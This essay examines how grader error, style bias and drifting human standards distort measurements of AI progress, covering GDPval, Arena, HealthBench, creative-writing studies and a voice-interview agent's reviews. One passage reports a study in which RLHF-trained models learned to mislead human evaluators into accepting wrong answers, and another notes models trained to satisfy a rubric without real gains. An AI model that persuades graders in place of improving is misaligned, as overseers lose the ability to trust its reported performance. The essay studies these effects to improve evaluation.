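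These figures are only an illustration. GDPval allows ties, and its agreement measure gives them half credit, so its 71% isn't quite the agreement on win-or-lose choices that the formula needs. GDPval's own results also show that a can't be the same for every comparison. With a fixed at 0.82, no observed win rate could fall below 18% or rise above 82%, even for a hopeless or a perfect model. GPT-4o won 12.5%. (GPT-5.5's 84.9% is above the upper limit, but it includes ties.)

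Experts are presumably right nearly always when one deliverable is much better, and little better than chance when the two are close. Suppose half the comparisons are clear, with a = 0.95, and half are close, with a = 0.60. Average agreement is again 71%, but the score now shows 90% of a gain made in the clear comparisons and only 20% of a gain made in the close ones. A new model therefore gets almost full credit for turning clear losses into clear wins, but little for turning narrow losses into narrow wins.

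Grader error matters more as models approach the professionals' level, because more of the comparisons are close. Suppose the true win rate rises from 60% to 70%, but graders' accuracy drops from 85% to 70% because the new deliverables are harder to tell from a professional's. The observed win rate then rises only from 57% to 58%. Scores can therefore plateau because comparisons get harder, even if graders' standards stay the same. GDPval's scores kept rising through the 50% mark, so this effect can't have hidden the improvement there, though it may have made it look smaller.

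### When graders prefer the better-looking answer

Errors can also push scores up. In GDPval, presentation clearly matters a lot. The prompt that raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points also eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. File type makes a large difference too. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won only 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks but 45% to 48% on spreadsheets, PDFs and slides. GPT-5 won 22% on plain text.

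This doesn't show that Claude won on appearance alone, because plain-text tasks come from different occupations and may be harder for other reasons. Layout is also part of the work in a slide deck, and a PDF full of black squares is bad work even if the analysis is sound. A grader who prefers the better-looking deliverable is mistaken only when its content is worse and the grader doesn't notice.

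In public chat comparisons that is a more serious risk, since users vote in moments and often can't check the answer. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang (2024), in *Does Style Matter?*, tried to measure the effect in votes on Arena, the chat-comparison site. They added a term for style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + s))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two models, and s is the advantage that A's answer gets from differences in length and in the use of headings, bold type and lists. Arena estimates all of these together from the votes, then ranks models by strength alone. If s is 0.3, for example, A wins 57% of votes against an equally strong model.

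Length had by far the largest effect of the four. After the correction, small models such as GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. If each generation writes longer and more heavily formatted answers than the one before, the uncorrected trend would show newer models beating older ones even if the content hadn't improved.

Controlling for length can remove part of a real advantage, because a longer answer is sometimes better for covering something the shorter one left out. It also doesn't adjust for other features, such as flattery or a confident tone. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which reached second place on Arena. The version Meta released ranked far lower.

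An experiment with known right answers separates approval from quality more cleanly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method that rewards a model for answers people are likely to approve. The models answered questions about long passages and wrote programs. People then had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each output was correct.

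After the training, people judged more of the outputs correct, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct both before and after training, and graders approve 90% of the correct ones each time. If graders approve 40% of the wrong answers before training and 64% after, overall approval rises from 65% to 77%. A chart of approval would show a 12-point gain between two equally accurate models.

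GDPval's graders are much better placed than these to avoid being swayed by a confident tone. They know the occupation, have the reference files and spend over an hour on each comparison. But GDPval has no answer key to check them against. OpenAI asked a second group of experts to look at GPT-5's losses. If experts also checked its wins for errors the first grader had missed, that would show how much of the rise comes from persuasion. I expect it to be a small part, but the published results don't measure it.

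### HealthBench: checklists written by physicians

Another way to grade open-ended work is to break the judgement into many small ones. Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this for medical advice in OpenAI's *HealthBench*, which has 5,000 conversations, each with its own checklist. A group of 262 physicians wrote the checklists, which contain more than 48,000 criteria in total. A criterion might add points if the answer tells the user to call an ambulance, or subtract them if it recommends an unsafe dose.

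The score is the points earned divided by the most points an answer could earn. Suppose a checklist has three good behaviours worth 10, 6 and 4 points and one bad behaviour worth −8. An answer that shows the first two good behaviours and the bad one gets 16 − 8 = 8 points out of 20, or 40%.

A judge model, GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. To test the judge, physicians marked some of the same answers against the same criteria. GPT-4.1 matched the other physicians' marks better than the average physician did in five of the benchmark's seven themes. It is therefore about as reliable as a physician at this job, though that standard is lower than it sounds because physicians often disagreed with one another.

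The same judge graded every model, so a change of grader can't explain the rise from 16% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 32% for GPT-4o and 60% for o3. OpenAI reports a later rise on a separate benchmark, HealthBench Professional, from 49.5% for GPT-5.5 to 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Plotting both benchmarks on one chart would be misleading, because Sol's 60.5% next to o3's 60% would look like more than a year without progress.

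Checklists share some of the problems of pairwise comparison. If the judge marks each criterion correctly with probability a, the share of criteria that an answer appears to meet moves towards 50%, with its distance from 50% shrinking by the same factor, 2a − 1. A longer answer also has more chances to mention listed items, though the negative criteria discourage a model from mentioning everything. And a checklist gives no extra credit for a useful point that no physician listed in advance.

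## Creative writing: is progress really slower?

Creative writing is where people most often allege that AI has stopped improving or even got worse. Jared Friedman of the start-up investment firm Y Combinator writes in its *Requests for Startups* that as language models got better at coding and mathematics, "they've actually gotten worse at writing". His full entry, quoted in Fogarty's *Is AI getting worse at writing?* (2026), contains no data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded the point for GPT-5.2, telling developers "I think we just screwed that up" about its prose, according to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman admits GPT-5.2's writing quality was "screwed up" by OpenAI* (2026). But *Fabula* (2026), which describes a storytelling tool built with professional writers, remarks that new models' creative writing appears to be improving.

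A flat score could support the claim that the average piece is no better, that the best pieces are no better, or that the pieces are no more varied. Very little data shows whether average or best pieces have improved from one model generation to the next. The evidence on variety is better, and some measures show a decline.

### The average piece

The clearest comparison of two generations, *Art or Artifice?* (2023), shows a large improvement. Researchers summarised the plots of 12 *New Yorker* stories in a sentence each, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story of similar length from every summary. Ten experts, including creative-writing teachers and literary agents, judged the resulting 48 stories without knowing who wrote them. Three experts assessed each story, using 14 yes-or-no tests.

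| Share of tests passed | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | *New Yorker* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 tests | 8.7% | 27.9% | 30.0% | 84.7% |
| Pacing | 8.3% | 52.8% | 61.1% | 94.4% |
| No clichés | 2.8% | 44.4% | 19.4% | 91.7% |
| Original form | 2.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 63.9% |
| Meaning beneath the surface | 2.8% | 11.1% | 5.6% | 88.9% |

GPT-4 passed three times as many tests as GPT-3.5, although the two models had received the same mark for their GRE essays. Each expert read all four versions of a plot together, so the gain can't be explained by some experts being stricter than others. The experts agreed moderately on single tests, with an average kappa of 0.41. Their counts of how many tests each story passed correlated at 0.69.

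GPT-4 was much better at pacing and avoiding clichés, but only slightly better at original form or subtext. The low scores for all three models may be partly due to the set-up. The researchers had the models expand their stories repeatedly, up to 20 times, until the length matched, which probably added padding.

Later expert studies used different tasks, so they don't extend this series. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers, nearly all from Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes, competed with three AI models at imitating acclaimed authors. Expert judges preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time when the models worked from a prompt alone. In 2023, experts had ranked the *New Yorker* story first 89% of the time. The small gap between these figures doesn't show that AI barely improved, because the *New Yorker* story had to beat three AI stories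 instead of one, its writers were more established, and the pieces were several times longer.

The best-known claim of a plateau comes from *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (Haase, Hanel and Pokutta, 2025), which tested 14 models and found no evidence of improvement over the previous 18 to 24 months. It used two psychological tests of creativity. The word test asks for ten nouns that are as different in meaning as possible, and a program scores the distances between them. The uses test asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, such as a fork, and a judge model rates their originality. Human graders therefore can't have caused the flat result, but neither test involves writing a story.

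On the word test, GPT-4o scored at the 43rd percentile of human test takers, whereas Cropley had put GPT-4 at the 83rd in 2023. This compares two different models across two separate studies, and the word test is sensitive to the prompt. Naming the test in the prompt lifted Claude 3.5 Sonnet from the 49th percentile to the 78th. (It lifted GPT-4o by only 6 points, so wording may not explain the whole drop.)

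On the uses test, the average originality score rose from 3.22 for GPT-4 in 2023 to 3.67 in the new sample. Haase and colleagues count this as no significant change (p = 0.059). But the rise was large, about 1.4 standard deviations, and the comparison used only five objects, too few to support a claim that nothing had changed.

It is safer to compare models within the study, where the prompts and scoring were the same:

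| Model | Word test (percentile) | Uses test (percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 78 |
| o3-mini | 36 | 77 |
| GPT-4.5 | 75 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78 | 69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82 | 70 |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o by 32 points on one test and lost by 8 on the other. Whether OpenAI's models became more creative therefore depends on the test.

Creative-writing leaderboards cover more models, but they rely on judge models. EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3 runs each of 32 prompts three times. A judge model scores the pieces against a rubric and also compares them in pairs to produce an Elo rating. LLM Stats' copy of the ranking, *Creative Writing v3*, lists Grok 4.1 Thinking first with 1,721.9 and a Qwen3 model third with 87.5. The first number is evidently an Elo rating and the second a rubric percentage, so a trend line through that list would be meaningless.

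Even a consistent leaderboard would probably understate progress. *LitBench* tested judge models on 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories, and the best standard model agreed with human preferences 73% of the time. If the human choice counts as correct, the same shrinkage as in GDPval would make a true rise in win rate from 50% to 80% look like a rise from 50% to 64%. A judge model trained on story preferences agreed 78% of the time, so the same rise would look like 50% to 67%. Reddit users' preferences are also not expert judgements, and in *Art or Artifice?* judge models' verdicts on the 14 tests did not track the experts'.

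### The best pieces

A writer can ask a model for many drafts and keep one, so the best piece may matter more than the average. The existing figures show how often models produced top work at one date, but not whether that has changed. Haase and colleagues found that 3 of 1,061 responses on the uses test, or 0.28%, reached the top 10% of human scores. In *Art or Artifice?*, an AI story came first in 4 of the experts' 36 rankings, and Claude wrote three of those four stories.

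A newer model's best story can be worse than an older model's even when its average is higher. Suppose the older model's stories average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the newer model's average 65 with a standard deviation of 6. The best of 100 drafts is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, which is 85 points for the older model and 80 for the newer one. A benchmark that takes one draft per prompt would show only the 5-point gain in the average.

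It is realistic to worry that the best drafts have suffered, because newer models do seem to repeat themselves more. But research on that repetition measures differences in the text rather than in its quality, so it can't settle the question.

### The variety of pieces

Variety includes both how much one model's answers differ from each other and how much answers differ between models. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made both a prominent concern. In its main example, 25 models each answered "Write a metaphor involving time" 50 times, and the responses reportedly formed two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

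In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. About 80% of the answers compared time to a river, 18% to a sculptor, 16% to a pickpocket and 14% to a weaver, and there were many rarer comparisons. The shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. Among answers that used only one, 85% compared time to a river. In a set of 2,150 responses from the original project, 90% used the river and 3% used weaving. The fall from 90% to 80% is poor evidence that variety has grown, because the models and the wording of the prompt differed.

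*Artificial Hivemind* measured similarity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with related meanings. It treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, against a baseline of about 0.11 that is typical for answers to unrelated prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues object that answers to the same prompt share a topic and format, so they score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceed 0.8. Ordinary same-prompt pairs exceed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. It is hard to say whether that is a lot without human answers to the same prompts.

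Those studies cover single points in time. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, looked for a trend across 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered every prompt once. A program then compared the answers of models from different companies that came out around the same time, using

distance = 1 − cosine similarity of the two embeddings

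A distance of 0 means the embeddings point in the same direction. On the uses test, the average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On 100 open-ended prompts from real users, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Both declines appeared in all 1,000 resamples, which varied the model representing each company.

The larger decline may partly reflect response length. Patel and colleagues turned each model's whole list of uses into a single embedding, so if newer models write longer lists, those lists will tend to include the same uses and look more alike. They say future work should check response length.

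A second study of the trend found that the direction depends on the measure. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, took five families of freely downloadable models, with one release from each family in 2024, 2025 and 2026. They collected at least 30 answers per model to each of 279 prompts and compared them on 25 measures. For differences between models, some of the results were:

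| Measure | Change in distance, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | −10.0% |
| Content matched sentence by sentence | +9.6% |
| Wording in common (ROUGE-L) | +3.2% |
| Range of vocabulary | +78.0% |
| Use of lists | −39.8% |
| Stock closing phrases | +169.0% |

A plus sign means that the models grew further apart. Whole-answer embeddings reproduce Patel and colleagues' finding, but the sentence-by-sentence measure gives the opposite result. When people rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning, their ratings correlated at 0.61 with the sentence measure and 0.42 with the embeddings. That favours the sentence measure, though 90 pairs is a small sample. Some of the growing differences are also trivial, such as different stock closings, which don't offer the reader different ideas.

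The result is clearer for repetition within one model. Of the 22 measures that changed significantly, 17 showed a model's answers becoming more alike. Someone who asks one model for ten story ideas is therefore likely to get a narrower set than in 2024. The models in this study were fairly small, and the leading commercial ones may behave differently. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably raises measured variety, so a model's default answers don't show the full range of what it can write.

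### Why training may have favoured mathematics and code

There is a good reason to expect writing to improve more slowly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, something scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. This takes a vast number of scores, so the scorer has to be cheap and dependable. For a mathematics problem, *Writing-Zero* (2025) gives a rule that fits on one line:

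reward = 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the correct one, and −1 otherwise

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with much of the recent progress on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. There is no comparable rule for checking a short story.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits this account. It examined four measures of progress and found acceleration in three: Epoch AI's general capabilities index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these three, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Epoch AI warns that all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. This warning is about what the data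 cover, and none of the four measures tests creative writing.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, even though its answers are perfectly checkable. On each of its unusual machine-learning problems, a model gets five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and a program scores the results. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on this kind of set-up, though it also has little data from before reasoning models. If that explanation is right, progress depends on whether a lab trains for a task, and an automatic score only makes that training easier.

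Altman also attributes GPT-5.2's weaker writing to priorities. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI "Screwed Up" GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reports that OpenAI had put coding and reasoning first, and that Altman called the result a resource trade-off, not a permanent direction. A chief executive has little reason to invent a fault in the company's own product, so this is decent evidence that GPT-5.2 wrote worse than it could have. Friedman makes the stronger claim that the rewards which improve code "actively flatten voice and style". If so, more effort on code would damage writing even if a lab had resources to spare.

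*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) offers some indirect support for this stronger claim. It had models continue professionally written stories, then measured how predictable each continuation was to the same model. The models' text was consistently more predictable than the professional writers'. This is partly an effect of the method, since a model's own text should be more predictable to it than someone else's. But the gap was wider for models trained to follow instructions or to reason than for their base models, and less predictable text tended to get higher quality scores. These results suggest that training after the base model is one cause of flat prose, but they don't show that rewards for code in particular are the cause.

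### Rewards for writing

Labs can also build a reward for tasks that have no answer key. *Writing-Zero* trains a judge model to critique and compare two pieces of creative writing, then uses its judgments to train the writing model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a language model use a good reference answer to draft a checklist of essential points, optional points and common mistakes for each question. The score on the checklist becomes the reward. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), training on a mix of checkable and rubric rewards did better than training on either alone.

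So the lack of an automatic reward is an obstacle, but not a permanent one. But a model trained this way learns to score well with the grader, including in ways the grader can't detect. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, the training distorted the model's sentence lengths, paragraphing and use of semicolons. Simple programs that rewarded human-like habits moved those features back towards normal, while the rubric-based reward stayed about the same. The distorted prose had scored equally well on the rubric, so a chart of rubric scores would not have shown that the writing had become more human.

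*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) trained a reward model on edits that experts made to AI prose. The model picked the better text 74% of the time, and a check with nine professional writers supported its judgments. The text it helped produce was better, but still "no where near expert quality writing".

### A limit of the models, or a choice?

The best evidence on this question comes from fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared passages of up to 450 words by MFA-trained writers with passages by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on the complete works of 30 authors, one author at a time, and repeated the comparison. The readers were 28 MFA-trained writers, who never judged their own passages, and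 516 college-educated members of the public.

The study reports its results as odds ratios, which here compare the AI's odds of winning with the human's and so make a modest lead look large. An odds ratio of 1.87, for example, goes with the AI winning 58% of the time. The table converts the results for prompted models in the same way:

| AI passage preferred | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
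| MFA-trained readers, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| MFA-trained readers, match to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, match to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

MFA-trained readers rejected GPT-4o's prose when the model was only prompted, but narrowly preferred it after fine-tuning on each author's complete works. The underlying model was the same, so their earlier verdict can't have come from a fixed limit of GPT-4o, at least for short passages. Access to the complete works does help with imitation, but a larger body of work did not produce a bigger advantage, and the median cost was only $81 per author. That suggests the training mainly changed the model's habits. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

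The results also depend on who is grading. General readers already preferred the prompted AI's writing quality to the human writers'. They agreed with each other barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the MFA-trained readers), but with 516 readers, the average preference is still clear. A lab that trains its models on votes from general readers like these could see its scores rise for years while experts saw no improvement.

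The passages were short and the prompts specified their content in detail, so good results on them don't show that a model can plan a novel or invent its own style. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) reports that a model trained for fiction beat GPT-5.5 on seven benchmarks of first chapters, but the model's developers also put together the benchmarks. The paper suggests, plausibly, that assistants learn to answer questions and resolve uncertainty, while a novelist has to keep questions open.

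Training choices are therefore the most likely reason that experts dislike default AI prose, and probably part of the reason that models repeat themselves. It is still unclear whether writing has improved more slowly than mathematics, because the measurements are weak. Experts in 2023 saw a threefold gain between two model generations, but later studies changed the task, the human writers or the grader, so their results can't be compared directly with that gain. Experts' growing preference for professional work produced by AI shows that human graders can detect steady gains on open-ended tasks. To find out whether fiction has improved as steadily, one panel of experts would need to read stories by GPT-4 and its successors together, without knowing which model wrote them.

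## Human graders whose standards change

The experts who compared three AI stories with a *New Yorker* story read all four together, so a strict expert was equally strict with each. In long-running evaluations, the same graders rarely judge all the work together. Graders join and leave, and those who stay may change their standards.

In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) describe a case in which one new reviewer hid what was probably a real improvement. The agent, Zara, conducts job interviews by voice and video for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, reviewers marked 2,611 recorded interviews against a checklist with nine areas, including latency (how quickly the agent replies), audio quality and the structure of the conversation. The interviews came in 14 batches, roughly one a fortnight.

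Reviewer A marked interviews in every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and marked about half of each batch. A third reviewer marked part of one batch. In the batches that A and B both marked, B's marks averaged 0.79 standard deviations below A's.

The raw scores were flat, with a trend of 0.002 standard deviations a month. After adjusting for which reviewer gave each score, Zhang and Esposito found that quality rose by 0.53 standard deviations between late March and 10 August. Scores also varied much more with the reviewer than with the date. The batch alone explains 1.4% of the variation in scores, while the batch and reviewer together explain 16.2%.

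### How overlapping reviewers separate severity from quality

The adjustment works like this:

1. Compare the two reviewers' marks within each batch. Both were marking the same agent in the same fortnight, so the average gap between them comes from severity, as long as neither got harder interviews to mark.
2. Combine the gaps from the nine batches they shared, and add the result to B's marks. All the marks are now on A's scale.
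3. Compare the batches with one another.

In the 9 May batch, A did all the marking. In the 10 August batch, B marked 112 of the 260 interviews, or 43%, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34 standard deviations. Adjusted quality rose by 0.48 between those batches, but the raw average rose by only 0.13.

This works only because A and B overlapped. If B had replaced A on 21 May, the lower marks could just as well have meant that the agent had got worse.

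A single correction also works only for the overall index, because B wasn't harsher on every measure. B's marks were 1.40 standard deviations lower than A's for latency but only 0.13 lower for conversation structure, and B reported critical failures less often than A did. The two disagreed most on matters of degree, such as when a pause is too long.

### Did the reviewers' own standards move?

The adjustment assumes that each reviewer's severity stays constant, which was only roughly true. The gap between A and B ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations, which is more variation than chance would explain (p = 0.015), though it showed no trend. In the 1 June batch the gap was 0.53, so adding 0.79 to B's half of the marks makes the batch average about 0.13 too high on A's scale. An error of that size matters when comparing single fortnights, but much less when estimating a trend over five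 months.

Because A marked interviews throughout, the trend in A's marks alone needs no adjustment. Those marks rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month, slightly faster than the adjusted 0.102, so the correction for B did not create the rise.

The rise could still have come from A slowly becoming more lenient, even if the agent had not changed. If B had softened at the same rate, the gap between their marks would have stayed the same. The largest jump in the adjusted index, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the 21 May and 1 June batches, just after B joined and seven weeks after the last production release. B's arrival may have changed how A marked, for example if the two compared notes. Zhang and Esposito suggest other causes, including a delayed effect of that release, an unrecorded change to the agent, and a different mix of applicants. Having A re-mark some March recordings in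 August would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

The firm's support tickets provide evidence from outside the marking. From May to mid-September, complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to complaints about technical issues. The number of interview complaints stayed roughly level while the number of interviews about doubled, so complaints per interview fell by about 7% a month. Up to the end of August, a period that matches the marking more closely, complaints per interview fell by only 4% a month, which could easily be chance.

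The tickets are therefore better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size. A real improvement is still the most likely explanation, because the areas that improved were ones the engineers had worked on. For example, the share of interviews that lost marks for conversation structure fell from 63% to 23%.

### Exam graders drift too

Testing organisations have studied changes in graders' severity for decades. In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) estimated severity in five successive periods while the graders marked an essay from California's Golden State Examination. They found that the graders' severity drifted towards the mean.

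The group's average severity can stay the same while individual graders become harsher or more lenient, which makes the correction for each grader out of date. If a grader starts out 6 points too harsh and ends up 2 points too harsh, adding 6 points to all of that grader's marks would overstate the last essays' scores by 4 points.

Hoskens and Wilson also tried to reduce drift by giving team leaders feedback to pass on to the graders. The planned comparison with a control condition failed, and Hoskens and Wilson suspected that the team leaders had contaminated it.

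Using the same graders again doesn't guarantee the same standard either. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed graders of the writing paper in a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual graders' severity and consistency were unstable, so it was difficult, though not impossible, to predict how a grader would behave from the year before.

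In a well-run exam, changes in graders' standards can have little effect on final scores. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that graders became slightly harsher on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly harsher on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect on students was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide. This is the testing company's own summary, and shifts in opposite directions may have partly cancelled out. It also provides little evidence about an AI evaluation that recruits new experts for each model and never checks them against the previous group.

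### How re-marking old papers corrects a trend

The usual check is trend scoring, in which current graders re-mark a selection of answers from an earlier round. The quality of those answers can't have changed, so a change in their average mark, beyond random error, must come from the grading. Subtracting it from the apparent trend leaves the change in quality:

change in quality = change in average score − change in the marks of the old answers

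In *Equating a Mixed-Format Test With and Without Constructed-Response Anchor Items*, Liao, Wang and Cao (2019) did this at ETS for a licensing test for new educators. The test has 80 multiple-choice questions, worth 70% of the total, and seven written ones. When ETS reused two versions of the test, the researchers randomly picked more than 500 earlier candidates per version. They mixed those candidates' written answers with the new ones, and the new graders marked them all in the same way.

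Subtracting the average multiple-choice score from the average total gives the results for the written section, which is worth about 34 points:

| Written section | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Old candidates, original graders | 22.9 | 22.4 |
| New candidates, new graders | 21.6 | 23.6 |
| Apparent change | −1.3 | +1.2 |
| Change in grading, from the re-marked answers | −0.84 | +0.72 |
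| Change in quality | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The new graders were stricter on Version A and more lenient on Version B. On both, this accounts for more than half of the apparent change in written marks. The shifts are small compared with the differences between many AI models, but they occurred even in an established programme with two graders per answer, and they would add up if several in a row went in the same direction.

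Mixing the old answers with the new ones matters because a grader's opinion of one piece of work may depend on the piece before it. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin, 2026) adds this effect to the many-facet Rasch model, along with changes in how well graders tell good work from bad as they go through a pile. An older AI model's essay might look worse straight after one by a newer model than it did among essays from its own generation. Shuffling the two sets together means that old and new essays are read after a similar mix of work.

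Re-marking needn't be very expensive. Liao and colleagues got almost the same average when one person re-marked each answer as when two did. They also tried a cheaper method, estimating the difference between the old and new candidates from multiple-choice scores alone, but it produced errors of more than half a point on the total score, which ETS considers large for this test. This method would be especially unsafe for AI models because it assumes that a gain on machine-scored tasks brings a matching gain in written work.

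The choice of which old answers to re-mark can also make graders' standards seem to change when they haven't. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) give an extreme example in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. Every answer earns 1 or 2 points, and a second marking gives half of them a 1 and half a 2, whatever they got before. If someone re-marks 90 answers that got a 2 and 10 that got a 1, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5, and the graders seem to have become stricter. With 80 answers that got a 1 and 20 that got a 2, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and the same graders seem to have become more lenient.

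An AI company that re-marked only an old model's best-scoring answers would make the same mistake, because some of those answers got higher marks than they deserved by chance the first time. The simplest solution is to re-mark a selection with the same spread of marks as the whole set. Donoghue and Sgammato also recommend a method that works for other selections, if some answers were marked twice in the original round. For example, it takes answers whose first mark was a 2 and compares their second mark from that round with the mark they get now. If both average 1.5, the standard hasn't changed. In their simulations, this method rarely found drift where there was none.

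### Agreement targets and small sets of tasks

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) follows American pupils over long periods using trend scoring, in which software shows current graders a pool of answers from an earlier assessment. In 2020, for example, graders re-marked nine-year-olds' reading answers from 2012 (NCES, *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*).

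NCES, the federal agency that runs the assessment, accepts 60% exact agreement on a complex writing task with six score points. On tasks with four to six points, the new graders' agreement with the old marks should be within 10 percentage points of the old graders' agreement with one another.

An agreement target like this can miss a change in severity. Suppose two graders in the first round agree on 60% of essays, and their one-point disagreements go equally often in each direction. Years later, new graders also match 60% of the old marks, but every mark that differs is one point lower. The agreement rate is the same, but the average has fallen by 0.4 points. Trend scoring therefore also has to test the direction of the differences, commonly by comparing the two averages.

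A trend based on too few tasks is also unreliable, even if the graders are consistent. Officials rejected the results of NAEP's long-term writing test as unreliable after it had been given seven times since 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nationwide Writing Skills Test Deemed Unreliable*. Gary Phillips, then acting head of NCES, told Education Week (2000) that the trend had been based on "just using five or six [test] items". OpenAI's GRE comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used two essays per model.

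### When the criteria change

Graders may change what they look for. A constant correction for severity doesn't account for this, because it assumes that a grader has become harsher or milder about everything. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the 'GRE'® General Test* (2019), from ETS, describes drift as changes in how graders "interpret and use established scoring criteria". ETS guards against drift with calibration sets, which test whether graders have understood the rubric.

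Sometimes graders notice a problem that the rubric doesn't cover. In pre-release versions of Zara, the average overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 between spring and early summer, while the checklist scores hardly moved. One reviewer did almost all of this grading and could have become stricter, but impressions of the public version stayed flat over the same weeks, so the new versions probably did have a fault that the checklist missed. It makes sense to add a criterion in such cases, but future scores would no longer be comparable with past ones. A grader can also start applying a new criterion without recording it, and people reading the scores wouldn't know.

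Familiarity with AI writing could have a similar effect. A grader who gave extra credit for polished prose in 2023 may take it for granted by 2026. Suppose polish used to earn 10 points and now earns 4. Suppose also that the older model's answers are polished 20% of the time and the newer model's 90% of the time. Without the points for polish, the older model's answers score 60 and the newer model's score 64.

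| | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both marked by the original standard | 62.0 | 73.0 | 11.0 |
| Both marked by the new standard | 60.8 | 67.6 | 6.8 |
| Each marked by the standard of its time | 62.0 | 67.6 | 5.6 |

Re-marking the older answers by the new standard makes the comparison fair by that standard and changes the measured gain from 5.6 points to 6.8. It can't recover the 11-point gain that the original graders would have seen. Both the 6.8-point and 11-point gains are valid, but the two standards give polish different weight, so a chart should make clear which one it uses.

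Such a shift is hard to confirm after the fact, as with the once-merged human patches that METR's reviewers rejected.

### A machine rater that never changes

Comparing human graders with a grader whose standard is fixed can help show whether the humans' criteria have changed. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, made this comparison for ICLR, a large AI conference. The study covers 32,638 papers submitted from 2018 to 2025, with 124,615 human reviews and 81,850 reviews by language models. The language model reviews were all generated between February and April 2025 with one model family and one prompt, so the models applied the same standard to the 2018 and 2025 papers.

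Zheng measured how much reviewers rewarded abstracts for elaborate vocabulary (long words that aren't technical terms). The table shows the difference in review score, in standard deviations, between a paper at the 90th percentile for such words and one at the median, holding technical vocabulary, variation in sentence length and abstract length constant.

| Extra score for elaborate vocabulary | 2018–2020 | 2023–2025 |
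|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | +0.075 | +0.002 |
| Unchanging machine | +0.109 | +0.094 |

If only the papers had changed, the machine's figure should have moved in a similar way to the humans'. Zheng subtracts one change from the other:

change in standards = change for humans − change for the machine

Here the difference is −0.073 − (−0.014), or about −0.06. The difference is also significant in a test that uses the trend over all eight years. The same analysis run on forty lists of random words showed no comparable decline, so human scores hadn't simply become less predictable from any kind of wording. Reviewers also continued to give higher scores for varied sentence length, which the machine never did.

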